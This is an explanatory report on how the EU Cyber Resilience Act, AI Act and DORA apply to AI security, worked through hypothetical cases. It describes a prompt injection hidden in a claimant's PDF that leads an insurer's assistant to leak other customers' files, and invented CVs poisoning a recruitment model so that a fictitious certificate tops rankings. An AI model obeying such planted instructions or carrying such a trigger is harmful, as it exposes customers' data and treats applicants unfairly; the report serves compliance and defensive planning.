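The firm should write down the time on Friday when it became reasonably certain. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) says that the platform's first version does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The firm will therefore need its own records if an authority later questions the timing.

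The insurer benefits most from the message on Sunday, because it can then protect itself four days before the patch. It should give the firm a contact address that someone reads at weekends. It should also send the firm its logs promptly, since the firm may have no other way to see an attack on a customer's computers.

### The same case with a prompt injection

Now suppose that instead of malicious code, the PDF contains hidden instructions for the assistant to copy details from other customers' files into its reply to the claimant. On Friday 6 November, the insurer finds that a reply containing such details has gone out.

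A model's tendency to obey planted instructions is probably a vulnerability under the Act. The Act's definition includes the word "susceptibility", which describes this tendency fairly well. Unlike CISA's deadline table, the definition does not depend on a CVE identifier.

It is harder to say whether the product contains the vulnerability. It does if the model runs on the insurer's computers as part of the assistant. If the assistant calls a laboratory's hosted model, the firm might argue that the vulnerability belongs to the laboratory. That argument seems weak here, because the assistant reads strangers' documents and the firm decided to let it open other customers' files and send replies without approval.

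The evidence may also be inconclusive. The hidden text shows that someone attempted an attack, but the model might have mixed up the files by mistake. The firm's engineers could feed the same PDF to the assistant ten times without reproducing the result. To reach reasonable certainty, they would need a log of what the assistant read and did. If nobody kept one, the firm may never become "aware" in the legal sense. Manufacturers with good logs would then have more to report than those with poor ones.

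A week later, another attacker succeeds with different wording. The firm could face an endless series of 24-hour deadlines if each wording counts as a new vulnerability. But if all prompt injection counts as one vulnerability, a single report could cover every later attack, and the authorities would learn little. Defining the vulnerability by the attack's route through the product would make more sense. Access to other customers' files would be one vulnerability, however the attacker phrased the request, and leaking data through image links would be another.

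The firm also has no complete fix to describe in its final report. Limiting the assistant to one claim at a time would count as a mitigating measure and start the 14-day deadline for that report. The firm would then file the report while the weakness remained in the model.

The firm could also report the leak as a severe incident, since the assistant failed to keep data confidential. The final report would then be due a month after the notification, whether or not a fix existed. But not every incident at a customer qualifies; the BSI gives the example of a customer hit by a ransomware attack, where the attack cannot affect the product's security.

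If Microsoft is right that nobody exploited EchoLeak, that flaw would not have needed a report even if the duty had applied in 2025.

### The risk of collecting unpatched flaws

Under the reporting duty, officials in many countries may hold descriptions of unpatched flaws. An attacker who broke into the platform or one of the CSIRTs could find a list of flaws already known to be exploitable. Even a short description could help an attacker, as the advisory apparently did in the March 2026 attacks on Langflow.

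The Act limits how widely the details of a report are shared. In exceptional circumstances, the manufacturer can mark a report so that ENISA receives only part of the information until the CSIRT that took the report releases the rest. The CSIRT can also delay sharing the report with other countries on cybersecurity grounds. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page. ENISA says the reporting platform has security measures to protect confidentiality.

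These safeguards reduce the number of copies, but at least one CSIRT still has the full report. The duty's scope may limit the risk from a leak more than the safeguards do, because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already uses. A leak could still let many more attackers use them. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by keeping the early warning brief and leaving out working attack code.

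### What changes in December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, that is, ones that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. For the insurer, this should mean that a newly released assistant does not arrive with a version of PyTorch whose flaws have been public for months.

The Commission's guidance, as Orrick explains it, allows some risk to remain once the manufacturer has addressed it well enough to meet the Act's requirements. Without that allowance, a literal reading of the rule could also ban every assistant that reads outsiders' text, because prompt injection is known, practical and impossible to remove completely. If available measures cannot address the risk well enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The software firm might have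 to remove the assistant's access to other claims, even if customers liked having that access.

The manufacturer cannot justify the remaining risk by citing its own risk tolerance or costs. SCHUTZWERK adds that advice to run a product only on trusted networks does not replace a login on its control interface. Anyscale gave much the same advice when it left authentication out of Ray, but the manufacturer of a commercial product covered by the Act could not rely on that advice alone.

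Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials. With a copy, the insurer could check whether the assistant contains a newly announced flaw. But the bill is part of the manufacturer's technical documentation, which authorities can request, so the insurer should ask for access in its contract. In a survey from late 2025, ENISA found that more organisations were adopting these bills, though gaps remained in data quality, skills and completeness (Digital Watch, *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries*).

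Manufacturers must check the components they build into their products. The Act's recitals suggest looking at a component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, running extra security tests, or checking for a CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell its maintainer, fix the flaw and, where applicable, share the fix. For AI libraries, this could mean that volunteer maintainers get some help from the companies that profit from their work. Searching databases is less useful for models, since many of their weaknesses are not listed.

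The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and provide free security updates throughout the support period. This period lasts at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time, and it must be longer if they will use the product for longer. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. The insurer can compare that date with its plans before it buys.

Manufacturers must test their products regularly during the support period. According to Orrick, they must also review whether new threats call for new tests. That review is useful for prompt injection because attackers adapt.

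Some products on sale in 2028 will not meet these requirements. Orrick says that software is placed on the market when its manufacturer first supplies that version, not each time someone downloads it later. An assistant first released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside most of the Act for years if it received only minor updates. The insurer should ask for the CE mark instead of relying on the date of purchase.

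Manufacturers also lack a simple way to prove that they comply. No harmonised standard for the Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal by 27 July 2026, so following a standard did not yet give them a presumption of conformity. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can also count towards the EU AI Act's cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems.

### Updates that retrain the model

A substantial modification makes an updated product legally a new one. The manufacturer must assess its conformity again, but need not repeat tests on parts the change did not affect. An update is substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, or if it increases the security risk. A security update that lowers the risk without changing the intended purpose is not a substantial modification.

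Whether retraining a model counts as a security update or a substantial modification depends more on its effect than on the amount of code changed or the version number. An ordinary security patch may alter a few lines of code, whereas retraining can alter every weight in the file while the program around it stays the same. If the software firm retrains its model only to resist planted instructions, and tests show that it does so without new weaknesses, the change looks like a security update. If the new model can also read photographs, it gives attackers another way in, and the update is more likely to be a substantial modification.

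The firm can make this easier by describing planned retraining in its first risk assessment, with limits on what the model may do and tests that each new version must pass. A new version that stays within those limits does not change the model's purpose in an unforeseen way. The firm would still have to check that the risk had not increased, and keep its documentation up to date.

Releasing a larger model can also oblige a manufacturer to keep supporting the old one. A manufacturer may stop fixing an earlier version if its users can move to the latest one for free and without additional costs. SCHUTZWERK explains that ordinary testing and configuration do not count as additional costs, but new hardware does. If the new claims assistant needs graphics processors that the insurer doesn't have, the manufacturer must keep fixing the old one until its support period ends.

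Even a free update can be expensive for the insurer to test. The insurer should ask the firm to say whether each release changes the model, and to offer security fixes separately from new features where possible. Otherwise the insurer may have to accept a model that handles claims differently to get a fix for a PDF library.

### How ready manufacturers are

ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) presents a survey of small and medium-sized companies from February and March 2026, about six months before reporting began. According to CADE's *ENISA launches cybersecurity maturity model to help SMEs prepare*, 66% of the 194 organisations surveyed in 31 countries had heard of the Act, but many knew little about what it required in practice. More than 70% of the smaller firms said they needed practical help. Incident response, which firms need to meet the 24-hour deadline, was among the weakest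 areas.

The sample is small for so many countries, and the survey predates the Commission's guidance and the platform's opening, so some firms will have caught up. It also did not cover large manufacturers. Medium-sized companies did better than the smallest ones, which suggests that the insurer should worry most about specialist suppliers with a handful of staff. The insurer could ask such a supplier to show how it would have handled the November example.

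The number of reports filed through the platform will be better evidence of whether manufacturers are complying. But a low number could mean that there were few attacks or that manufacturers missed many of them. The platform also does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so its data alone cannot show how many early warnings arrived within 24 hours.

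## The EU AI Act: security duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's main security duties depend on what an AI system is for, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act covers software that a customer installs, whatever the customer does with it. If a system ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid, its provider must protect it against attacks on the model as well as ordinary break-ins, and the organisation using it has duties too. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028.

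### What makes a system high-risk

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. An AI system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is that its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

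A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that only converts CVs to a common layout might be exempt, but one that scores applicants would not be, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with examples by February 2026, but they were still in draft in late July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

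The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but does not mention claims handling. If the insurer bought a system to rank its job applicants, that system would be high-risk.

### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the article does not set a minimum number of years.

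The provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they come from people, other systems or the system itself. Backups and fail-safe plans can help. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs are reused as training data. A recruitment system that learned from its own past rankings could reinforce its mistakes.

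On cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That covers ordinary software flaws such as a missing login. The article then names five threats specific to AI:

| Threat named in Article 15 | What it could look like in a recruitment system |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants invented CVs in a dataset, and the model learns to favour a certain phrase |
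| Model poisoning | The provider builds on a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples | An applicant adds carefully chosen words that raise the score without improving the application |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone sends the system many queries to recover details of the CVs it learned from |
| Model flaws | A weakness in the model's design lets an applicant change how it ranks everyone |

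For each threat, the provider must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. "Resolve" is close in meaning to remediation and "control" to mitigation, so the article allows for remaining weaknesses.

Article 15 does not list prompt injection. But an instruction hidden in a CV is arguably an adversarial example, which the Article describes as an input designed to make the model err, and the model's tendency to follow the instruction is arguably a model flaw. Either way, the general duty to resist attacks by outsiders should cover prompt injection.

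### What "appropriate" leaves open

The technical measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This wording lets one article cover both a hospital scanner and a hiring tool, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular system is secure enough.

Article 15 does not specify what kind of attacker a system must resist. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, withstood a larger share of prompt injection attacks when the attacker could query it less often. A provider could report its result against a weak attacker or a persistent one, and the article does not state which result counts or whether either would be good enough.

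Article 9, on risk management, narrows the provider's choice a little. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. It needs to address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or information for users. Its risk-management measures must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a defence that was adequate in 2024 may not be adequate in 2028. But the provider still chooses the thresholds, and the Act sets no numerical threshold that an authority could cite if it disagreed.

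### What the provider and the deployer must do

The provider answers for how the system is built, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do when using it.

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Design and test the system to meet Article 15 | Follow the instructions for use |
| Human oversight | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with the training and authority to do so |
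| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Watch the system in use and pass relevant information to the provider |
| Logs | Keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep those it controls for at least six months |
| The system presents a risk | Investigate at once and inform the market surveillance authority | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system |
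| Serious incident | Report it to the authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it | Tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority |

The provider has 10 days to report a death and two days to report a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must make the report itself.

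A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty to report serious incidents does not cover a vulnerability that has led to none of these, even if attackers are exploiting it. Exploitation alone is enough to trigger the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting duty.

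Article 26 requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use, and most of their security work will come from those instructions. The article does not require them to look for vulnerabilities. A deployer breaches the Act if it ignores, for example, an instruction to install updates within a week or to restrict who can upload documents. Deployers should therefore read the instructions before they buy a system, and check that they have the staff to carry them out.

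An employer must also tell its workers and their representatives that it will use a high-risk system at the workplace before it does so, and tell applicants that such a system is used to help make decisions about them. A financial institution that complies with the governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting the monitoring duty.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

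The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. An employer that pays for a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank CVs has given it a high-risk purpose. The employer then becomes the provider of a recruitment system and must meet Article 15, even though it cannot see the model's training data or change its weights.

The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But it does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms could therefore leave the employer without the information it needs to meet its duties.

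A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Adjusting a setting that the instructions describe should not count. Retraining a purchased model on the employer's own past hires could well count, because it may change the model's accuracy, biases and resistance to attack.

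A provider must also have a written agreement with any company whose model, tool or component it builds into a high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider will get. Free and open-source tools are exempt, so the maintainers of a tool like Langflow have no duty to the provider under this rule. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, even those released under an open-source licence.

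### The most capable general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for models that can serve many purposes, such as the large language models behind most assistants. If a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

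The protection duty should make it harder for attackers to steal or tamper with a model's weights at the laboratory. It does little for a deployer whose assistant obeys a hidden instruction in an email, because that attack doesn't require breaking into the laboratory. Adversarial testing could help more, but its purpose under the Act is to find systemic risks, not weaknesses in one customer's set-up. Firms that build on a model benefit more from the provider's duty to give them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, which applies unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk.

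Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems built on their provider's own model. If an AI laboratory sold a recruitment system built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory, and a national authority would supervise the employer using the system.

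### Draft standards for security

The EU intends technical standards to define "appropriate" more precisely. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains what a cybersecurity standard should contain. Such a standard cannot prescribe measures for every system, but it can set security objectives and specify how to test whether a system meets them. The researchers expected most objectives to apply to the whole system, because defences inside a model or dataset may not be perfectly effective. That fits the evidence on prompt injection, where controls outside the model have been more effective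 than those inside it.

The resulting draft is prEN 18282, published in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It would require the provider to describe the system's circumstances, identify vulnerabilities and threats, work out which risks matter, choose measures, test them and document the results. It sets separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of Article 15's five threats. Other clauses cover when to test, what to assume the attacker knows, and which results are acceptable. A provider would then have to state which kind of attacker its test results apply to.

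The draft standard covers only weaknesses specific to AI, such as harmful code that runs when someone loads a model file, as with PyTorch. It does not cover the conventional security of servers and networks. A provider could follow all of it and still leave login turned off, as Ray did. The presumption of conformity would not protect that provider, because it applies only to what the standard covers.

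Prompt injection gets less space than the older attacks. The draft defines its direct and indirect forms, but the clause on threats to generative AI is about a page long at most. The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if the provider justifies this in its documentation. A rule like this is unavoidable while defences are immature, but it leaves the provider to decide, in part, which measures to use.

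The public enquiry on the draft opened in mid-May 2026 and ran until 15 July in Germany, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN. A standards catalogue listed the final version for publication on 12 January 2027. Following the standard brings no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

Developing standards faster may lower their quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry are then not addressed until the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a gap pointed out in July 2026 could remain in the first published standard.

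The committee that writes the harmonised standards will decide much of what counts as secure under Article 15, so who sits on it matters more than it would for a law with detailed requirements of its own. A complaint to the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards and to make consultants disclose their clients.

### Quality management, and why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

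One standard for the Act, EN 18286, was published in summer 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to have, which consists of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring a high-risk system. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The catalogue still listed it as "not harmonised" in June, when the final vote closed, so providers should check that the Official Journal has cited the standard before they rely on it. Even with a citation, complying with EN 18286 would show that a provider has a process for handling security, but not that a particular model resists poisoning.

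Many suppliers instead advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. JRC found that the standard's objectives and approach do not match the AI Act's. Such international standards mainly protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, and they cover how an organisation is run. The Act protects the people the AI affects and sets requirements that each high-risk system must meet. A certified supplier could therefore sell a recruitment system that nobody had tested for data poisoning.

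An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value. The researchers thought parts of the standard could be reused in the European one, and a certified supplier probably already keeps some of the records the Act requires. A buyer should also ask for the product's test results.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act can count towards Article 15

A high-risk AI system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the system and its provider's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The provider therefore does not have to prove the system's cybersecurity twice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act to make it easier to notice.

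Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the provider's EU declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration about encryption and software updates, for example, would not show that the model resists poisoned data. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still have to be met separately. The rule also applies only to products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers, and that Act does not normally cover a recruitment system that employers use through a browser.

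Article 15 will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements take effect.

### The new dates

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It changed the dates for high-risk systems as follows:

| Kind of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
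| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. Compliance would have cost providers more than expected, and they would not have known what the rules required. This argument is strong for Article 15, because the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in August 2026.

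The case for delay is weaker for deployers. The Omnibus also postponed their duties to keep logs, monitor the system and stop using it if it presents a risk. These duties depend little on a technical standard. Job applicants will go another 16 months without these protections, and attackers could poison data during that time.

The delay also increases the number of systems that the high-risk requirements may never apply to. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have 16 more months to bring exempt systems to market, and afterwards a reason to avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make the systems safer.

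The standards may still not be ready by the later date. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have guidance and other support in place in time. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which would give the same presumption of conformity.

### A poisoned recruitment system

Suppose a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants. Its provider first sold it in January 2028, so the high-risk duties apply in full. In May 2028 researchers discover that someone planted invented CVs in a public dataset used to train the model. As a result, the system puts any applicant who mentions a certain fictitious certificate at the top of its ranking. The retailer finds the dataset listed in the system's AI bill of materials and contacts the provider.

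The provider has to remove the invented CVs and retrain the model from a clean starting point, because a patch cannot remove what the model learned and some backdoors survive further training. The work will take six weeks.

| Stage | Retailer (deployer) | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Tells the provider. If the rankings may threaten applicants' rights, stops using the system and informs the authority | Investigates. If the system no longer meets the Act, immediately corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls it and tells its customers |
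| Following days | Keeps the logs and searches past applications for the certificate; recruiters read new CVs themselves | Keeps a copy of the poisoned model; blocks the phrase as a mitigation |
| If the logs show a serious incident | Tells the provider immediately, then the authority | Reports within 15 days, and informs the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause |
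| After six weeks | Checks the new instructions and accuracy figures before using the system again | Tests the new model, decides whether it needs a new conformity assessment, and releases it |

The retailer should not retrain the model itself. It probably lacks the training data, and the change could make it the provider under the Act. The Act does not require an outside body to assess recruitment systems, so the provider can carry out any new conformity assessment itself.

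The provider and the retailer would still dispute several points, including whether the flaw breaches the Act. Article 15 requires appropriate measures against poisoning but does not require immunity from it, so a provider that had checked its data carefully could argue that its system still conforms. The retailer would answer that a system is not resilient if anyone can beat it with a made-up certificate.

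It is also unclear whether the flaw puts fundamental rights at risk, which would require the retailer to stop using the system. The flaw clearly would if the invented CVs had taught the model to give women lower scores. A trick that helps anyone who knows about it is unfair to other applicants, but it may not be discrimination in law. For the same reason, even if the retailer finds that dozens of people used the trick, it may not have a serious incident to report.

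The law requires corrective action "immediately" but sets no deadline for retraining, so the provider could comply on the first day by disabling the system. It might prefer to block the phrase and keep the system running. Whether that is enough depends on how confident anyone can be that the model learned no other exploitable behaviour from the invented CVs, since the researchers may have found only the most obvious one.

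Article 26 also does not require the retailer to reconsider people it has already rejected. The retailer could use the logs to find them, but it only has to keep the logs for six months unless other laws require longer.

If the provider had first sold the system in November 2027, the system would instead be exempt from Article 15 as long as its design stayed the same. Retraining the same model on cleaner data may not count as a significant change to the design, but the Omnibus does not specify this. A cautious provider might block the phrase and leave the poisoned model in place to avoid risking the exemption.

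A retailer choosing a system in December 2026 would therefore need to rely on the contract for protection. The contract could require prompt notice of poisoned training data, set a deadline for retraining, and provide an earlier clean version to use in the meantime.

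## Banks: DORA in the EU and supervisors' expectations in the UK

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) dictates some of the terms of an EU bank's contracts with technology suppliers, whereas a retailer can decide for itself what to demand from the supplier of its recruitment system. DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it binds the organisation that uses the technology, whoever made it. The UK's financial regulators have warned that AI leaves banks less time to patch vulnerabilities, but their advice on AI is not binding.

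### DORA's rules on vulnerabilities

Much of the detail is in technical standards, which are also law. Article 10 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which covers vulnerabilities and patches, requires banks to run automated scans at least once a week on systems that support "critical or important functions". Broadly, those are functions whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. How often a bank must scan other systems depends on their risk.

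The bank must also track the third-party libraries, including open-source ones, used in services that support these functions, and watch for new versions. For ready-made software in less important functions, it must track libraries only "to the extent possible".

DORA lets each bank set its own deadlines for installing patches, whereas CISA's three-day rule gives US federal agencies much less freedom. But the bank must consider how serious the vulnerability is and how important the affected system is, so it could not easily defend a long deadline for a dangerous flaw. It must also test patches before installing them, have an emergency procedure, and decide who must be told when a deadline slips.

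Article 10 can also cover prompt injection, whether or not the vulnerability has a CVE identifier. The bank must record any vulnerability it detects in its systems and monitor what happens to it. The article mentions other mitigation measures as well as patches.

The bank must check whether its suppliers handle vulnerabilities in their services and whether they promptly report at least the critical ones to the bank, along with statistics and trends. It must also ask them to investigate relevant vulnerabilities, find the root causes and take mitigating action. Article 10 does not oblige a supplier to agree, so that obligation has to come from the contract. The bank remains fully responsible either way.

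### Incidents, contracts and the register

Another technical standard sets the time limits for reporting major incidents (European Commission, 2024). A bank must send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. These rules do not require a bank to report a vulnerability that has not led to a major incident, though it can voluntarily report a significant cyber threat.

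Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% began with a failure at a supplier, and only about 10% were cybersecurity incidents. A bank therefore has to plan for supplier failures as well as cyberattacks.

DORA also requires certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists them: notice of incidents, continuity and disaster recovery, access to data and its return or deletion, termination rights, cooperation with regulators, audits and inspections, and limits on subcontracting. Suppliers that support a critical or important function must also take part in penetration tests modelled on real attackers and meet further conditions on subcontracting.

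Every firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the EU's three supervisors for banking, insurance and financial markets, use these registers to work out which suppliers the whole sector depends on.

### A customer assistant on a hosted model

Suppose a bank in the EU has an assistant in its mobile app that answers questions about customers' accounts and can block a lost card. The bank buys the assistant from a software supplier. The supplier runs it on its own servers and sends each question to a model hosted by an AI laboratory. The bank has a contract with the supplier but not with the laboratory.

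The bank first has to decide whether the assistant supports a critical or important function. An assistant that only explains opening hours probably does not, but one that customers rely on to block stolen cards might, especially if the telephone line is slow. If the assistant does support such a function, the weekly scans and the stricter contract terms apply.

| Duty under DORA | What the bank can do itself | What it needs from the software supplier |
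|---|---|---|
| Scan at least weekly | Scan its own servers and the connector to its account system | Scan results for the supplier's servers, or permission to test them |
| Track libraries | List those in the code it runs | A bill of materials for the assistant, updated with each release |
| Learn of critical vulnerabilities | Follow public databases | Notice of flaws in the assistant and in the laboratory's service |
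| Set patch deadlines | Apply them to its own machines | Agreement to deadlines for the supplier's machines |
| Verify repairs | Repeat known attacks on the assistant | Evidence of what changed and when |
| Report major incidents | Classify the incident and notify the authority | Early warning, and the relevant logs |
| Plan for the supplier's failure | Keep enough staff to block cards by telephone | Return of the bank's data and help with moving to another service |

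The weekly scan covers the bank's end of this arrangement but not the model, which a scanner can detect only as a web address that answers requests. The scanner cannot check the weights for a backdoor, and no version number shows whether the model will follow instructions hidden in a document. If the laboratory replaced the model, or an attacker found hidden instructions that the model would follow, the next scan would give the same results as the last one.

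Article 10 requires automated "scanning and assessments", which could include a more useful test. Every week, the bank could send a fixed set of injection attacks to a test copy of the assistant, plus some from a tool that adapts its wording. A sudden rise in successful attacks would suggest that the model or the supplier's safeguards had changed. The bank would need the supplier's permission for this too.

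Incident reporting also depends on the supplier. Suppose the supplier phones at 10:00 on a Tuesday to say that the assistant has shown some customers other people's account details, and at 15:00 the bank classifies this as a major incident. The bank has until 19:00 to notify its authority, but the supplier and the laboratory hold the logs that contain most of the facts. If the supplier had known about the leak since Saturday, customers would have gone three days without a warning, yet the bank would not have missed a deadline because it was unaware of the leak.

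### What to ask the supplier for

Before it signs, the bank could ask the software supplier for:

- the name and version of the model, the company that hosts it, and notice before any of these change;
- notice within hours of any critical vulnerability or suspected leak, whether or not it has a CVE identifier, and the same commitment from the laboratory to the supplier;
- deadlines for patching the supplier's own servers, and a contact who answers at weekends;
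- after a repair on the supplier's or laboratory's servers, like Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, the date of the repair and the result of any search for earlier attacks;
- results of prompt injection tests on the whole assistant, with the test conditions;
- a way for the bank to switch off the assistant's access to accounts without waiting for the supplier.

The bank should look for evidence in the supplier's answers. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes a case brought by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The PRA found that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps because the manager relied on a supplier's confirmations that were partly statements of intent, such as "We patch critical flaws promptly" would be. Evidence is something the bank can check, such as a list of last year's critical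 flaws with the dates on which the supplier learned of each one and fixed it.

### What a scan from outside can see

Banks can also buy ratings of their suppliers' security. Black Kite, which sells such ratings, found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies (eSecurity Planet, *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Ratings like these rely on external scans. The scanner looks for internet-facing servers that seem to belong to a company, reads the software versions they report, and checks those versions against known flaws. It could find an exposed Ray dashboard or an old Langflow server, but it cannot inspect systems behind a firewall, the model's weights, or what an assistant is allowed to do with a customer's account.

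Outside scans can also be wrong about the servers they detect. Some software distributors fix a flaw without changing the main version number, so a patched server looks vulnerable. A server running Langflow 1.8.2, by contrast, could look safe while still being vulnerable.

Because Black Kite's figure counts companies, a firm with one forgotten test server could count the same as a firm whose main product is open to attack. Large companies have more servers, so they have more chances of a bad result. The 34.2% alone doesn't show that AI companies patch worse than other suppliers. Black Kite also profits when banks worry about their suppliers. A finding about a particular supplier is more useful to a bank than the overall figure. The bank can ask which server is affected, whether the assistant depends on it, and when the supplier will fix it.

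### When the supplier refuses

The bank may ask for all this and not get it. Only a few laboratories make the leading models, and a medium-sized bank has little influence over them. In this example, the bank isn't the laboratory's customer. The software supplier probably buys access on standard terms, and it cannot promise the bank more notice or better evidence than it receives itself.

DORA covers such chains. The Czech National Bank's *laws and regulations* on DORA include a March 2025 standard on what a firm must determine and assess when a supplier subcontracts services that support critical or important functions. But an assessment doesn't give a bank any bargaining power, and it may only record that the laboratory refused.

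The EU has responded by supervising the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology providers, based on each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. The authorities will assess whether these providers manage their risks well enough. Because they act for the whole sector, they can insist on answers that a single bank would be unlikely to get.

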